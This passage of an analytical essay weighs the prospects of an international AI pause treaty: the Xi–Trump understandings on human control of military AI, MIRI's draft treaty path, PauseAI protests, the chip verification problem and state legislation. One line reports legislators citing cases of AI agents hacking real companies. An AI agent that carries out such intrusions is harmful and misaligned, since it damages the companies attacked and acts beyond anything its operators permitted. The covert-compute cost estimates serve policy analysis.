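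Xi asked Trump to coordinate on safety and help ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so this is Beijing's version. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

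The most specific result was the understanding on human involvement in major military operations that Bessent reported. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how this would work or be monitored. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation.

Comparing these results with the steps that MIRI thinks could lead to a full agreement shows how early the process is.

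| Step in MIRI's path | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure | None announced; the reported understanding concerns human involvement in military operations |
| Secure channel between senior officials | Agreed in principle in September |
| Advance notice of major training runs | None announced |
| Joint tests of verification methods | None announced |
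| Verifiable limits on training | None announced |

The order of the protests and the meeting does not show that the protests had any effect. The presidents had put AI on their agenda in September, and Xi had called in the summer for AI to stay "always under human control". The military understanding also has a precedent from the 2024 Asia-Pacific summit in Peru, where Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Pravda's Slovak report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. Extending that principle to other major operations is a natural next step for diplomats, but the protesters had asked for something else, and Trump's public answer to their request was close to a no.

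The events can't show whether the marches slightly raised the chance of the military understanding, say from 60 to 61 percent, because we would expect to see the same events either way. Better evidence would be an official mentioning the protests or a shift towards the protesters' own demand, and neither has appeared so far.

In another protest later in the month, hundreds of people marched through London to demand a pause, Yeni Şafak reported. PauseAI's British branch organised the march. One marcher called for an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems, and another for international regulation and collaboration. In February the marchers had asked company chiefs to support a pause publicly. The G20 summit in December is the presidents' last scheduled chance to agree on anything before the red lines deadline passes.

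### Whether Washington would sign

Trump's rejection of global rules is a serious problem for treaty campaigners, but his government has still restricted AI companies. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration will therefore stop a model when it wants to, but it refuses to give other countries a say.

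MIRI's draft partly answers that objection, because nobody could outvote the United States on a two-member council that must decide unanimously. Campaigners could present it to Trump as a deal between two leaders. But the draft also requires Chinese inspectors at American training sites and their approval for each monitored run. It's hard to imagine 67 senators accepting this soon. Bessent also said after Shenzhen that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument against any halt that China would accept.

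Campaigners reply that political will can change fast after a crisis, and Ronald Reagan did change his approach during the nuclear freeze movement. Scher and colleagues admit that the will doesn't exist today and offer their text for a time when it does. That is a reasonable use of a draft treaty, but it makes the plan depend on a shock or a new president. Trump has about two years left in office, which may be too long to wait on the shortest timelines that campaigners cite.

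### Whether China would

Western campaigners have no partners who can march in Beijing. When this is raised, they usually reply that Xi already says he wants coordination, so the obstacle is in Washington. His statements are believable up to a point, because the leading country would lose more from a halt than a country behind it, and China is behind.

But Xi's other proposals suggest that he may not support a halt. In July he urged countries to adopt open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, The Daily Jagran reported. A treaty that limits capability would have to restrict which models developers may publish. Xi could support incident hotlines, human control of weapons and a global body in Shanghai, and still refuse a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether he would refuse, because no American president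 has proposed such a limit to him.

American chip policy makes an offer harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that China was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the supply chain that MIRI wants to monitor will no longer run through a few companies friendly to the United States.

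### Whether anyone could catch a cheat

Missiles are large and sit in known places, but chips are small and training runs look much alike from outside. At 2025 prices, 1,000 hidden H100 chips would cost about $31 million. Running at half speed, they would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Inspectors probably couldn't guarantee finding every cluster of that size in a country as large as China or the United States.

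The strict limit provides a margin for error, so enforcers might not have to catch every violation. It is far below today's frontier, and a cheat who just exceeded it would only match models that already exist. Training a model with 10²⁷ calculations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would take a secret project something like 100,000 of the same chips running for eight months. The chips would cost about $3 billion and draw perhaps 140 megawatts, and intelligence agencies are quite good at finding buildings that use that much power.

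The margin depends on stopping research. If methods kept improving threefold each year, after three years a secret project could get the same result with about 3,700 chips, for roughly $120 million. The draft therefore needs verification for both chips and research, though it is much more believable for chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a covert state project is one of the main ways their agreement could fail.

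### Whose treaty it would be

Industry could capture a treaty, just as it could a national law. The employees' letter gives some reason for this worry, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and it asks for tools rather than limits. Governments could build those tools, put company experts in charge of them and never slow AI development. They could also set up licences that only the existing labs can afford.

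PauseAI's precise demand protects the movement better than it would protect a treaty, because diplomats will draft the treaty in private and companies will advise them. Voters could judge an agreement by whether it forbids anything the leading labs were planning to do next year. MIRI's draft clearly passes this test, and a framework for "pacing" might, depending on who can order a slowdown.

### Laws that could pass sooner

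The last worry is that a campaign for a distant treaty takes effort away from laws that legislators could pass now. In September 2026, the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI issued a joint statement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". These sponsors' laws have already passed, while no treaty campaign has yet got governments to open negotiations.

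The two efforts overlap more than the objection suggests. MIRI's draft would require each country to create or empower an agency to enforce the rules at home, and its path begins with each country tracking its own chips, so work on national law helps prepare for a treaty. Asking for international action can also help at home. A week after the employees' letter, the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called in the same statement for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer 2026, *STATEMENT*). One congressman is thin evidence, but his statement supports the point.

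The conflict is sharpest over money and volunteers' time, and how to divide them depends partly on a treaty's chances. Gould, a member of PauseAI Australia, said his initial gut feeling was about a 15 percent chance of a pause treaty, which he had since raised, though to "nowhere near 50%". Under the invented figures used earlier to compare targets, a treaty campaign had to add about 4 percentage points to a treaty's chances to match a campaign for a national law. That is about a quarter of Gould's original 15 percent, a large share to credit to one campaign. But if an American halt would gain only six months, those figures overvalue a national law, and a treaty campaign would need to add far less than 4 points to be the better choice.
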